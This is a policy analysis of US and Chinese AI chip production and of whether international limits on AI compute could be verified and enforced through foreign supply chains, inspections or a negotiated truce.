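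Imports could bring parity only on a scale that no American government has considered. CNAS (2026) found that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI data centres, so a chip sold to China is often one that an American company would have bought. IFP describes two ways this happens: a Chinese order can use up stock that American customers are waiting for, or take factory capacity that would have made chips for them. Each diverted chip then counts twice in the ratio. Even so, starting from the case with only Chinese memory, China would need

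(520 − 14 × 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 164 million H100e

of diverted chips by 2030. That is almost a quarter of everything American designers are likely to make in those five years, and about 50 times what Chinese companies applied to buy between December 2025 and May 2026. Beijing would also have to let them in.

### A breakthrough in lithography

China would need its own lithography machines to expand its most advanced chip production without permission from the Dutch government. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses the time ASML took to develop its machines to estimate when China will have its own.

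The forecast uses two methods. One takes the time the industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the year China began. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took 23 years, from a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre production in 2020. Counting from 2015, when Beijing made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when the serious work began, gives 2044. The other method matches China's best machine to an old ASML one and adds the time ASML then needed to reach commercial production. China's 2025 EUV prototype resembles ASML's demonstration tools of 2006–2008, and adding the 12 to 14 years ASML needed gives 2037–2039. For the older deep ultraviolet machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, the two methods together give 2032–2038.

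ASML's history is weak evidence of how quickly China can develop its own lithography machines. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon, and China has hired former ASML staff and bought second-hand parts. The Chinese state will also pay for work that no private supplier would risk. AI could speed up development further, which AI Futures Project treats as a large source of uncertainty. But China could also be slower than ASML, which relies on 5,100 suppliers, some of them already the best in the world when it started. Chinese chipmakers have also rarely agreed to test domestic machines on real wafers. The main exception is SMIC's trial of a 28-nanometre machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei.

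Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China. In March 2026 he predicted that it would have fully Chinese deep ultraviolet machines by 2030, along with "pre-commercial" EUV ones. He and the AI Futures Project may not disagree much about EUV, because such machines can stay pre-commercial for years, as ASML's did from 2006 to 2019. They disagree mainly about deep ultraviolet machines, which he expects at least two years earlier than the project does.

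Even Patel's dates would barely change the balance in 2030. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could already make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Twenty million dies would be enough for 10 million Ascend 950s, equal to 5 million H100e. That is less than 3% of what American companies are likely to add in 2030. More machines would help only if China could also get enough memory. EUV would make each chip better, but even if it arrived early enough to double the speed of every Chinese chip made in 2030 in the best case, China's stock would be 87 million H100e instead of 60 million. The American stock would still be almost five times as large.

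### American money and electricity

The American projection depends on companies spending much more than they do now. Nvidia's output has to grow more than fourfold between 2026 and 2028. With chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, buyers would have to spend about two and a half times as much in 2028 as in 2026. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing or new investors.

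If American companies' spending stayed at its 2026 level, their compute would grow more slowly but still reach about 235 million H100e in 2030, 17 times as much as China could build with its own memory. For the ratio to fall to two, with China at 42 million H100e, American companies could add only about 60 million in the four years from 2027, an eighth of the projected amount. That would require a collapse of the AI industry that spared China's chipmakers and smugglers, which seems unlikely.

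Electricity is a more serious limit. The American stock of 520 million H100e would need about 110 gigawatts if all the chips were as efficient as Nvidia says Rubin is, with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If they managed only half that improvement, it would need 220. Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?* cites a McKinsey projection that American data centres of all kinds could use more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 183 in 2024. Spread over the year, that comes to

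600,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 68 gigawatts

At those efficiencies, 68 gigawatts would run only 160 million to 320 million H100e, even if all of it went to AI. American companies would then have far more chips than they could power at home, and would probably buy fewer. The ratio of usable American compute to China's 42 million H100e would be between four and eight, instead of 12.

China is not short of electricity. *US vs China* reports that the country added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds in 2024, against 51 in the United States, and cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China will have 400 gigawatts to spare by 2030. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips and keep old ones longer, but it can't make up for a lack of chips.

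Only an extreme power shortage would produce parity by itself. Even for the US to have just twice China's compute, with China at 42 million H100e, American AI data centres would have to stay between 18 and 36 gigawatts. They had about 21 at the start of 2026, if seven-tenths of the world's capacity was American, so construction would have to stop within a year or two. American companies can also build abroad. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates, India and Canada.

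The power shortage matters more if China also reaches its best case. If American companies could run only 160 million H100e while China reached 60 million, the ratio would be 2.7. Short of a war over Taiwan, this is the closest the two countries are likely to come by 2030. For it to happen, Chinese memory production would have to grow 18-fold in four years, Huawei's unreleased chips would have to work as planned, and American electricity supply would have to fall so far short of what AI companies want that they couldn't find enough abroad to make up the difference.

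## Why might limits have to be agreed before China can make its own chips?

The case for an early agreement is that the United States and its allies can count, ration and cut off much of China's supply of AI chips today, but will lose these powers as China builds its own industry. How soon this happens depends on how strict the limit is. In 2026 China is probably making enough chips without foreign memory to exceed the strictest proposed cap on AI training more than a thousand times over. For a much looser cap, which would be easier to police, China's dependence on foreign memory should matter until about 2028, and its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools into the 2030s.

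### The argument step by step

1. Neither government would trust the other's declarations, so a limit needs a count of chips that does not depend on them.
2. Foreign suppliers can provide that count for China. They also give Washington something to offer (relief from export controls) and a penalty for cheating (cutting supply).
3. Chinese factories will replace those suppliers within a few years.
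4. Other ways of counting chips and punishing cheats will not be ready by then, or Beijing will not accept them.
5. The two governments should therefore agree on limits while the foreign suppliers still matter.

The mistrust is hard to dispute, but there is doubt about how much the suppliers provide, how soon China can replace them, and whether inspectors could do the same job.

### What the proposals take for granted

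The most detailed proposal is a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

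Within 120 days, each country would also have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into a declared, monitored facility. The rule would also cover smaller clusters whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, such as a cluster of eleven Huawei Ascend 910Cs.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Better methods also cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. The draft also restricts AI research to try to slow these improvements.

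Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and production would stop at any plant they could not monitor. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow, but they cite China's "emerging domestic supply chain" as a caveat.

Other verification papers start from the same concentration of chipmaking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Seven call for a register of chip locations and six for tracking chip production, but only three call for inspectors in chip factories and two for restrictions on exports of chipmaking tools. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would work today, and that at worst governments could halt production.

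Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because small sites are hard to find and a developer might split one training run among many of them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have only one.

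These figures describe the world's output. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), for example, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. But counting China's chips from outside depends on where China gets its own supply, which has already become less concentrated. About two-thirds of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 probably contain no foreign memory.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also have to monitor SMIC's and CXMT's plants, so counting those chips would not rely on foreign suppliers. Foreign suppliers would provide a separate check on the inspectors' findings and some of the pressure needed to get Beijing to let the inspectors in.

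### What each foreign supplier provides

TSMC and its customers know how many leading-edge chips they make, and customs records show roughly where the chips go. But the records are unreliable when a buyer lies, as in 2024, when Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Smuggled chips are also missing from the records, so Washington has never had a precise count of the chips China gets, even though China depends on TSMC.

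Finished chips have also lost bargaining value. Beijing has kept most of the H200s licensed for sale to China out of the mainland. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Washington was getting little in return for chips that China did not want.

Cutting off China's chip supply would still penalize it for cheating, but slowly. The chips already in China would keep running, so it could break the agreement with a three-month training run and finish before the loss of new chips mattered. The penalty would also be milder under a treaty than it is now. Today a country that stops adding chips falls behind quickly because other countries keep adding them. If a treaty had frozen everyone's compute, China would fall behind only once the others started building again.

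SMIC already has spare capacity for weaker chips, so a Chinese substitute exists if quality does not matter. But SMIC is unlikely to match TSMC's best processes before the 2030s.

Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so outsiders can use records of memory sales to work out the most chips China can make. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that the foreign HBM Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024 was enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips. The method already misses the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. It will become less useful as CXMT's output grows, since outsiders know much less about CXMT than about Samsung.

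High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best thing Washington has to trade now, as Beijing's request for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks suggests. But cutting off HBM sales would be a weaker penalty than it seems, because American rules already forbid most of them and Washington can't control smuggling. Washington would first have to allow sales under an agreement so that it could stop them after a breach. While sales were allowed, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to stockpile, as they did in late 2024. Small, regular deliveries would limit how much they could store.

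With the foreign stockpile running out and Chinese HBM still scarce, relief should be worth most to Beijing in the next two years.

ASML and the other makers of chipmaking tools know how many machines they have sold to China, and that number limits how many wafers Chinese factories can process. But the limit is too high to be much use for counting AI chips, because SMIC has far more capacity than Huawei's AI chips need.

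New chipmaking tools would be a valuable offer, but Washington could not easily take them back. An AI chip lasts a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many, so a country could join a treaty, build a supply chain and then withdraw. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues normally allows members to sell each other AI chips, but requires both Washington and Beijing to consent to any transfer of AI chipmaking tools.

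A ban on chipmaking tools limits what China can add later but doesn't affect the factories it already has. Governments still have room to tighten controls, since Epoch AI lists some tools for stacking logic dies as uncontrolled, including EV Group's wafer bonders and KLA's inspection machines. But that room is shrinking as Chinese toolmakers develop their own versions, such as the hybrid bonder that Naura unveiled in March 2026.

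*Servicing.* Chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so a factory would gradually lose output if foreign toolmakers stopped providing them. Of the four penalties, this could do the most damage to China's existing production. Repair visits and orders for parts also give toolmakers some idea of which machines are running.

The leverage from supplying spare parts could outlast the leverage from selling new chipmaking machines, because SMIC will still be using foreign machines after China starts making its own. It could also end sooner, if Chinese companies stockpile enough parts or learn to make them before they can make whole machines.

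| | Count from outside | Something to trade | Penalty for a breach | When Chinese substitutes would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | Fair for legal sales, poor for smuggled chips, none for chips made in China | Weak, since Beijing has been refusing H200s | Stops new foreign chips but not those already in China | Already, for weaker chips; 2030s for the best |
| HBM | A ceiling on chips that use HBM | Strong for now | Only if Washington first allows sales | Mostly between 2028 and 2030 |
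| Chipmaking tools | A very high ceiling on factory output | Strong, but hard to take back | Slows expansion | 2030 at the earliest for older lithography, more likely 2032–2038; later for extreme ultraviolet |
| Servicing | Some idea of which machines are running | Modest | Gradually reduces existing output | Unclear, perhaps the 2030s |

Beijing could also penalize Washington for breaking an agreement by restricting exports of rare earths. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes that Beijing controls roughly 70% of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025.

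### Why 325 chips matter more than parity

A country can be self-sufficient in chips while it is still far behind. The treaty draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations shows why that could be enough to defeat a limit. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it performs

989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

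A training run at the cap would therefore need

10²⁴ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 325 chips

Given a year instead of 90 days, about 80 would do.

About 640 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips are equivalent to 325 H100e. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, SMIC could make their processors from 27 wafers, and it can process tens of thousands of wafers a month. Any one of the 384-chip 910C systems Huawei has already deployed could reach the cap in just over three months.

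Huawei could make roughly one million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028, equal to about 1% of Nvidia's annual output. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, which is 3,000 times the cap. If Beijing declared 99.9% of them and hid the rest, the hidden chips could still carry out three prohibited training runs at once.

The same calculation gives a very different result for looser caps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

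| Cap on one training run | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of 1 million H100e | Would satellites find a single site this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 325 | 0.03% | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 0.3% | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 3% | Yes |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 33% | Yes |

Someone breaking the agreement could try to split a large training run among small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, although nobody knows whether this method can keep up with the best models. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need more than 30 sites, each just small enough to escape detection by satellite, and a third of the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028. It would be hard to keep that many chips out of the accounts and to stop the people involved from talking.

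A secret run just above 10²⁴ operations would also gain little at first, because developers have already published better models, but it would gain more each year if AI research continued. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, 10²⁴ operations in 2030 would achieve about as much as 8 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The example shows that outside records cannot enforce a strict cap exactly. The danger of a small breach would depend on how well the treaty's restrictions on research held up.

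If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, outside records alone are no longer enough to police it. One prohibited run needs about 325 H100e, and China does not have to wait until 2028 to get that many without foreign memory, since it is probably making about 500,000 in 2026. Unrecorded foreign chips are an even bigger problem. The low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100e, about 4,000 times what one prohibited run needs.

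### Who says that delay closes the option?

Few people say outright that limits have to be agreed before China can make its own chips. The clearest statement is in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware. Ansari writes that such mechanisms "have a window of opportunity determined by the continued concentration of advanced chip manufacturing". If engineers finish them after manufacturing is no longer concentrated, governments will be unable to make chipmakers adopt them.

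Ansari worries mainly about how long it will take to develop the tools to verify a treaty. Governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring and trade data, but the most suitable tools, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has been used for, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, enough chips would have meters by 2032–2034. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years once the technology exists, which would bring the date forward to between 2029 and 2033.

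Even the earliest of these dates is after CXMT's planned expansion in 2028. The United States could order Nvidia to build in meters, but Huawei would install them only if Beijing agreed. However, Ansari gives no date for the end of the concentration, saying only that it is about as far away as the new mechanisms.

Scher and colleagues make the point more briefly, listing looser "supply chain bottlenecks" among several things that become more likely the longer an agreement takes. They also list better algorithms, more hardware in more places, and the risk that AI systems will soon speed up AI research, all of which would be reasons to hurry even if China made no more chips.

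Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to get harder, but mainly because dangerous training will need fewer chips. The student essay in China Focus says time for rules is running out. It argues that a rule can work now because only about two dozen labs matter, but will be harder to enforce as commercial networks spread.

### Do export controls bring self-sufficiency closer?

If export controls make China self-sufficient in chips sooner, Washington may be using up its leverage. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reaches a similar conclusion. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because of smuggling.

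Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that strict controls now add little to China's efforts to make its own chips. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supply at any time, so it will keep subsidising its chipmakers even when controls loosen. Beijing's refusal of most H200s supports this, although the first controls, in 2022, did push some companies towards Chinese chips.

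Even if the objection is right and controls do speed up Chinese production, the case for an early agreement stands, because there is even less time to reach one. The objection is a better argument against tightening controls for several years and negotiating afterwards. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lax ones let the rival evade them indefinitely.

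A bigger problem is that Beijing may see such a deal as a way to keep China dependent. Washington can enforce an agreement through foreign supply only while China relies on that supply, and the MIRI draft would help prolong that reliance. The draft restricts research into better chipmaking, lets the two governments cap yearly chip production, and gives Washington a veto over new tools for Chinese factories. American companies would face the same research restrictions, but they would start well ahead.

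Leading Chinese military strategists already distrust arms control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, they describe it as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A treaty signed while Washington controlled the supply of chips would closely fit their description of arms control. Beijing might also doubt that Washington would keep supplying chips or memory once China had accepted limits, which is one form of the commitment problem. China's dependence on this supply, which would make an early agreement enforceable, therefore also makes Beijing less likely to sign one.

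### Could inspectors do the same job?

Several proposed methods of verifying an agreement do not require China to buy foreign chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including devices on the chips, equipment outside them such as network taps and power sensors, and programmes for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

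Chinese factories would also be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for advanced AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so in the coming years, because these plants are large and complex. Outsiders already know a good deal about SMIC's and CXMT's capacity. The greater risk is that the operator of a known plant would leave a small part of its output unreported. To catch 27 missing wafers, inspectors would need access to production records and the factory floor, probably all the time.

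Access to data centres carries a security risk that suppliers' records do not, because Samsung can count the memory it has sold without anyone entering a Chinese facility. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that a monitor inside a data centre could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The inspected government then restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to ask for more access. Better AI analysis could make this worse by letting inspectors infer more from the same data.

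Chips that can verify their own location could improve the count of foreign chips without inspections. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief says such chips could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and that Nvidia has reportedly built this feature. The feature would not help count Huawei's chips unless Huawei added it too.

Washington can currently make a rough count of China's AI chips without Beijing's agreement. As Chinese-made chips spread, a count would still be possible, but Washington would increasingly need Beijing's permission to make one. This is a strong reason to negotiate access to Chinese factories early, while Washington still has memory and chipmaking tools to offer in return.

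### Why would the leader sign?

Some American analysts think Washington should use its hold on the supply chain to stay ahead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. They object to treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inventory would look the same either way. They expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law. Instead of a treaty, they want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access, tools and expertise as broadly as it can.

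Some advocates of denying China chips object that inspectors would have to judge what a model is for. That is a strong objection to limits on models, but it applies less well to limits on chips or on the size of training runs, which do not require that judgement. These advocates also argue that neither computing time nor engineering talent can be inspected or capped. Yet denial requires Washington to trace chips, find smugglers and identify who is renting foreign data centres, and if none of that is possible, denial will fail too. They accept that current enforcement is leaky and want much stricter controls.

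Denial also works only while China lacks substitutes. Dodge and Hochberg put the "half-life" of the chokepoints at five to ten years and think good policy could achieve ten. That estimate is weak, because the works they cite for it date from 2022 to 2024, before much of CXMT's expansion, and because the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing it, according to a note at the end of the article. Even if the estimate is right, the advantage fades by the mid-2030s. Washington would then have had more years in the lead but would have little left to offer in exchange for a treaty.

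Whether those years are worth more than an agreement depends on what the lead is for. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's technological lead, but they think this is worthwhile because a superintelligent AI built by either country could kill everyone. Giving up the lead makes no sense to someone who sees AI mainly as a source of national power. Daley similarly argues that a government that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to accept monitoring, even without a cap. This is one reason others think an agreement is more likely near parity.

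Dodge and Hochberg also say that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. This is hard to reconcile with the Council on Foreign Relations' account of Beijing's "extreme skepticism", though the two may be describing different things. Beijing has proposed an international AI organisation and promoted global rules, but these require little of it compared with a verified limit on its own compute.

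### How much time do the production forecasts leave?

By the usual comparisons, Washington has plenty of time to agree limits, since Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2028 and China will probably need foreign lithography machines into the 2030s. Belfield thinks the chip supply chain is likely to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

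Comparing China's chip output with Nvidia's doesn't help in judging a strict cap. A treaty that bans runs above 10²⁴ operations has to account for hundreds of chips, however many Nvidia makes. The forecasts are more relevant to a looser agreement. With a cap of 10²⁷ operations, Chinese-made chips will start to matter around 2028, when one prohibited run would take about a third of the chips Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM.

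Chips made in China matter most for a limit on each country's total compute. American companies are on course to own about 41 million H100e at the end of 2026. If both countries froze their stocks then and Huawei secretly made another million H100e in 2028, China would gain the equivalent of 2.4% of the American total. That would be a serious breach but would hardly change the balance. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e in a year, equal to 29–44% of the frozen American total. Hiding that much would be very difficult, but Beijing could also withdraw from the agreement and build openly. An agreement on total compute could probably tolerate some uncounted Chinese production in 2028, but by 2030 it might need inspectors in the factories and some way to respond if China left.

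## Why might parity make an agreement easier?

The argument for waiting until the two countries reach parity is that either could then lose the race, so both would gain from calling it off. This explains quite well why talks are hard now, but it is a poor basis for a plan. On current forecasts, the two countries' compute will not be level by 2030, and a close race leaves less time to respond to cheating. Shared fear of AI itself might partly substitute for parity, and some kinds of limit do not require parity at all.

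### Who makes the argument?

The clearest American statement of the argument that parity makes an agreement easier is Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), written after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1. They argue that in a contest for powerful military technology, "the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a ...".

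In one analogy, the contest is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at mile zero should run. If both start at the same line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

In numbers, suppose that calling off the race is worth zero to both countries. The leader then prefers a truce if

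chance of winning × value of winning < chance of losing × cost of losing

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country prefers a truce whenever its chance of winning is below 75%. Both countries therefore want a truce if America's chance is between 25% and 75%, but only China does if America's chance is 90%.

A second American version of this argument appeared shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. China Books Review's *Before parity* compares China to the Soviet Union in the early nuclear age and concludes that a credible conversation about controlling AI "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities".

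Chinese writers seldom name parity as a condition, but they object to accepting limits from a position of weakness, which has a similar effect. *MAD problem* (2026) quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. Chinese officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and are wary of any deal that could lock China into the second tier.

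Scholars at Tsinghua University want the US and China to start cooperating now. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose better communication about AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing, and ask Washington to stop treating every part of AI governance as a way to contain China. None of their proposals would limit China's compute, so Beijing may not need parity for that kind of cooperation.

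### Equal limits and unequal stocks

An equal cap on compute would require a smaller cut from the leader if the two countries' stocks were closer in size. American companies are on course to own about 41 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, against roughly 4.4 million in China. If both countries had to stay below China's level, American companies would have to switch off almost 90% of their chips. If both had to stay below America's, China could grow its stock ninefold before reaching the limit. With stocks of 20 million and 18 million, a cap at the lower level would require the leader to switch off only a tenth of its chips.

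A freeze at present levels would not require shutting anything down, but China would be agreeing to a ninefold disadvantage in compute. An American who met Chinese advisers and lab directors before the May summit wrote in Townhall that, when an agreement was compared to US–Soviet nuclear cooperation, one of them replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union".

Goldstein and Salib, the best-known American advocates of a truce between equals, accept the Chinese objection in a later article, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026). They argue that China will not agree to slow down if the deal makes it permanently second. But they no longer rely on equality alone to get a mutual deal, and also want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development.

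### Why a leader far ahead keeps going

Goldstein and Salib also explain why a big lead can make a country race harder. An AI lead of 5% might bring 5% more of the world's economic output, while a lead of 10% might bring 20% more. If AI speeds up growth and the leader invests the proceeds in better AI, each increase in its lead is worth more than the last. Near a tie, extra effort gains little because the rival can match it.

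American politicians talk as though the lead is worth protecting. When Trump was asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

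Washington's compute policy also aims to increase the lead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes export controls as half of a strategy to widen the absolute gap. The controls restrict China's supply, while industrial policy and foreign partnerships expand America's. The planners hope the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, will dominate for a century. A mutual cap would make Washington give up the expansion half of this strategy.

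Some Americans think a wider gap would make an agreement more likely. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China will not accept real constraints while it thinks it can catch up. He believes tighter controls could extend the American lead in AI models from eight months to 18 or 24. China, he argues, would then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its better models to detect cheating. Anthropic similarly thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

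McGuire gives a plausible reason for China to sign an agreement, but not for the United States to. If the United States has just spent several years building an overwhelming lead, it will be less inclined to limit its own AI. He could answer that it would still want help keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which he considers a shared interest. That interest might lead to rules about releasing models, but it's a weak reason for the United States to cap its compute while it leads.

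A wider gap could also be dangerous before any agreement is signed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where their chips are made. A piece in China Books Review similarly predicts that China will have more reason for sabotage the further behind it thinks it is.

### What inspectors would find

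A country that depends on foreign suppliers has a reason to keep inspectors out. Inspectors at CXMT might learn which imported machine was limiting its memory production, and Washington could then restrict sales of that machine. CSIS expects China, as the weaker power, to conceal its factories' capacity and yields. If China could make its own replacement for the machine, revealing the same information would harm it less.

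This reason for secrecy would disappear if China became self-sufficient in chipmaking, which it could do without reaching parity. But China is likely to rely on foreign chipmaking tools into the 2030s, so the fear will not go away soon.

China would have more to hide than its supply problems. CSIS thinks it might disguise large clusters as ordinary industry, for example at aluminium smelters, and keep breakthroughs secret until they were fully developed. Washington might learn of them one or two years late. Daley notes that the same cluster can serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A stronger China would probably worry less about exposing its supply problems but just as much about exposing its military work. The United States would probably worry about exposing its own military work too.

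### Both sides have to feel vulnerable

Nuclear rivals restrain themselves partly because each can destroy the other. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* warns that superintelligent AI could end that balance, for instance by letting one side disable the other's nuclear weapons through cyberattacks.

Daley, in War on the Rocks, sees a problem with copying nuclear arms control. Some nuclear agreements rest on parity and on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, but an AI race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly "may offer no comparable basis for restraint". Two countries with equal compute could each still hope to win outright and no longer have to live with the other's power.

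Goldstein and Salib see the same prize, permanent domination, as a reason to stop, because it makes losing so terrible. Their answer works if each side can check that the other has stopped. If no truce is available, they say, evenly matched countries should "run like mad". Parity therefore makes a truce more attractive to both countries, but it also makes them race harder if they cannot trust a truce to hold.

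Fear of AI itself could make a leader feel vulnerable without parity. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is so costly that mutual control is strategically sound even for self-interested states. The earlier calculation shows how strong that fear would have to be. Suppose America has a 95% chance of winning if the race ends safely, losing is again three times as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is as bad as losing. America then prefers a truce if the chance of catastrophe is above

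0.8 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 21%

The race is worth 0.8 to America if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe would reduce that value by 3.8. If America's odds of winning were 75%, any risk of catastrophe would be enough to make it prefer a truce. A country that is far ahead can therefore want a truce, but only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is large.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American labs called for a slowdown, but neither government has endorsed one. On 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" and that particular concerns should not hold AI back (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, quoted in *MAD problem*, expects real momentum only after a tragic accident.

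### Should Washington ease the controls first?

Some supporters of a mutual pause want the US to ease export controls before negotiating, to give China a reason to trust it. Defenders of the controls object that this would give up America's best leverage. They argue that China will accept a pause if it is losing the race, but that with equal compute it would be well placed to compete and have no reason to stop. They therefore think the US should offer relief as part of the deal.

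They add that the controls, in place since 2022, have already harmed America's relations with Beijing. Removing them now would not undo that harm, but would give up the advantage the controls created.

Supporters of easing reply that leverage is useful only if a government intends to use it for a pause, and they see no sign that either the Biden or the Trump administration intended to. They think Washington has plenty of leverage over China anyway, and that trust is scarcer. Reversing a hostile act, they argue, does not restore all the trust it destroyed, but it restores more than continuing the act would. They note that Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 Washington was granting China permanent normal trade relations.

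Beijing's reaction to a slowdown plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the point about trust. In a September essay, Amodei urged the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. It is hard to present a pause as mutual while asking for tighter controls on one side.

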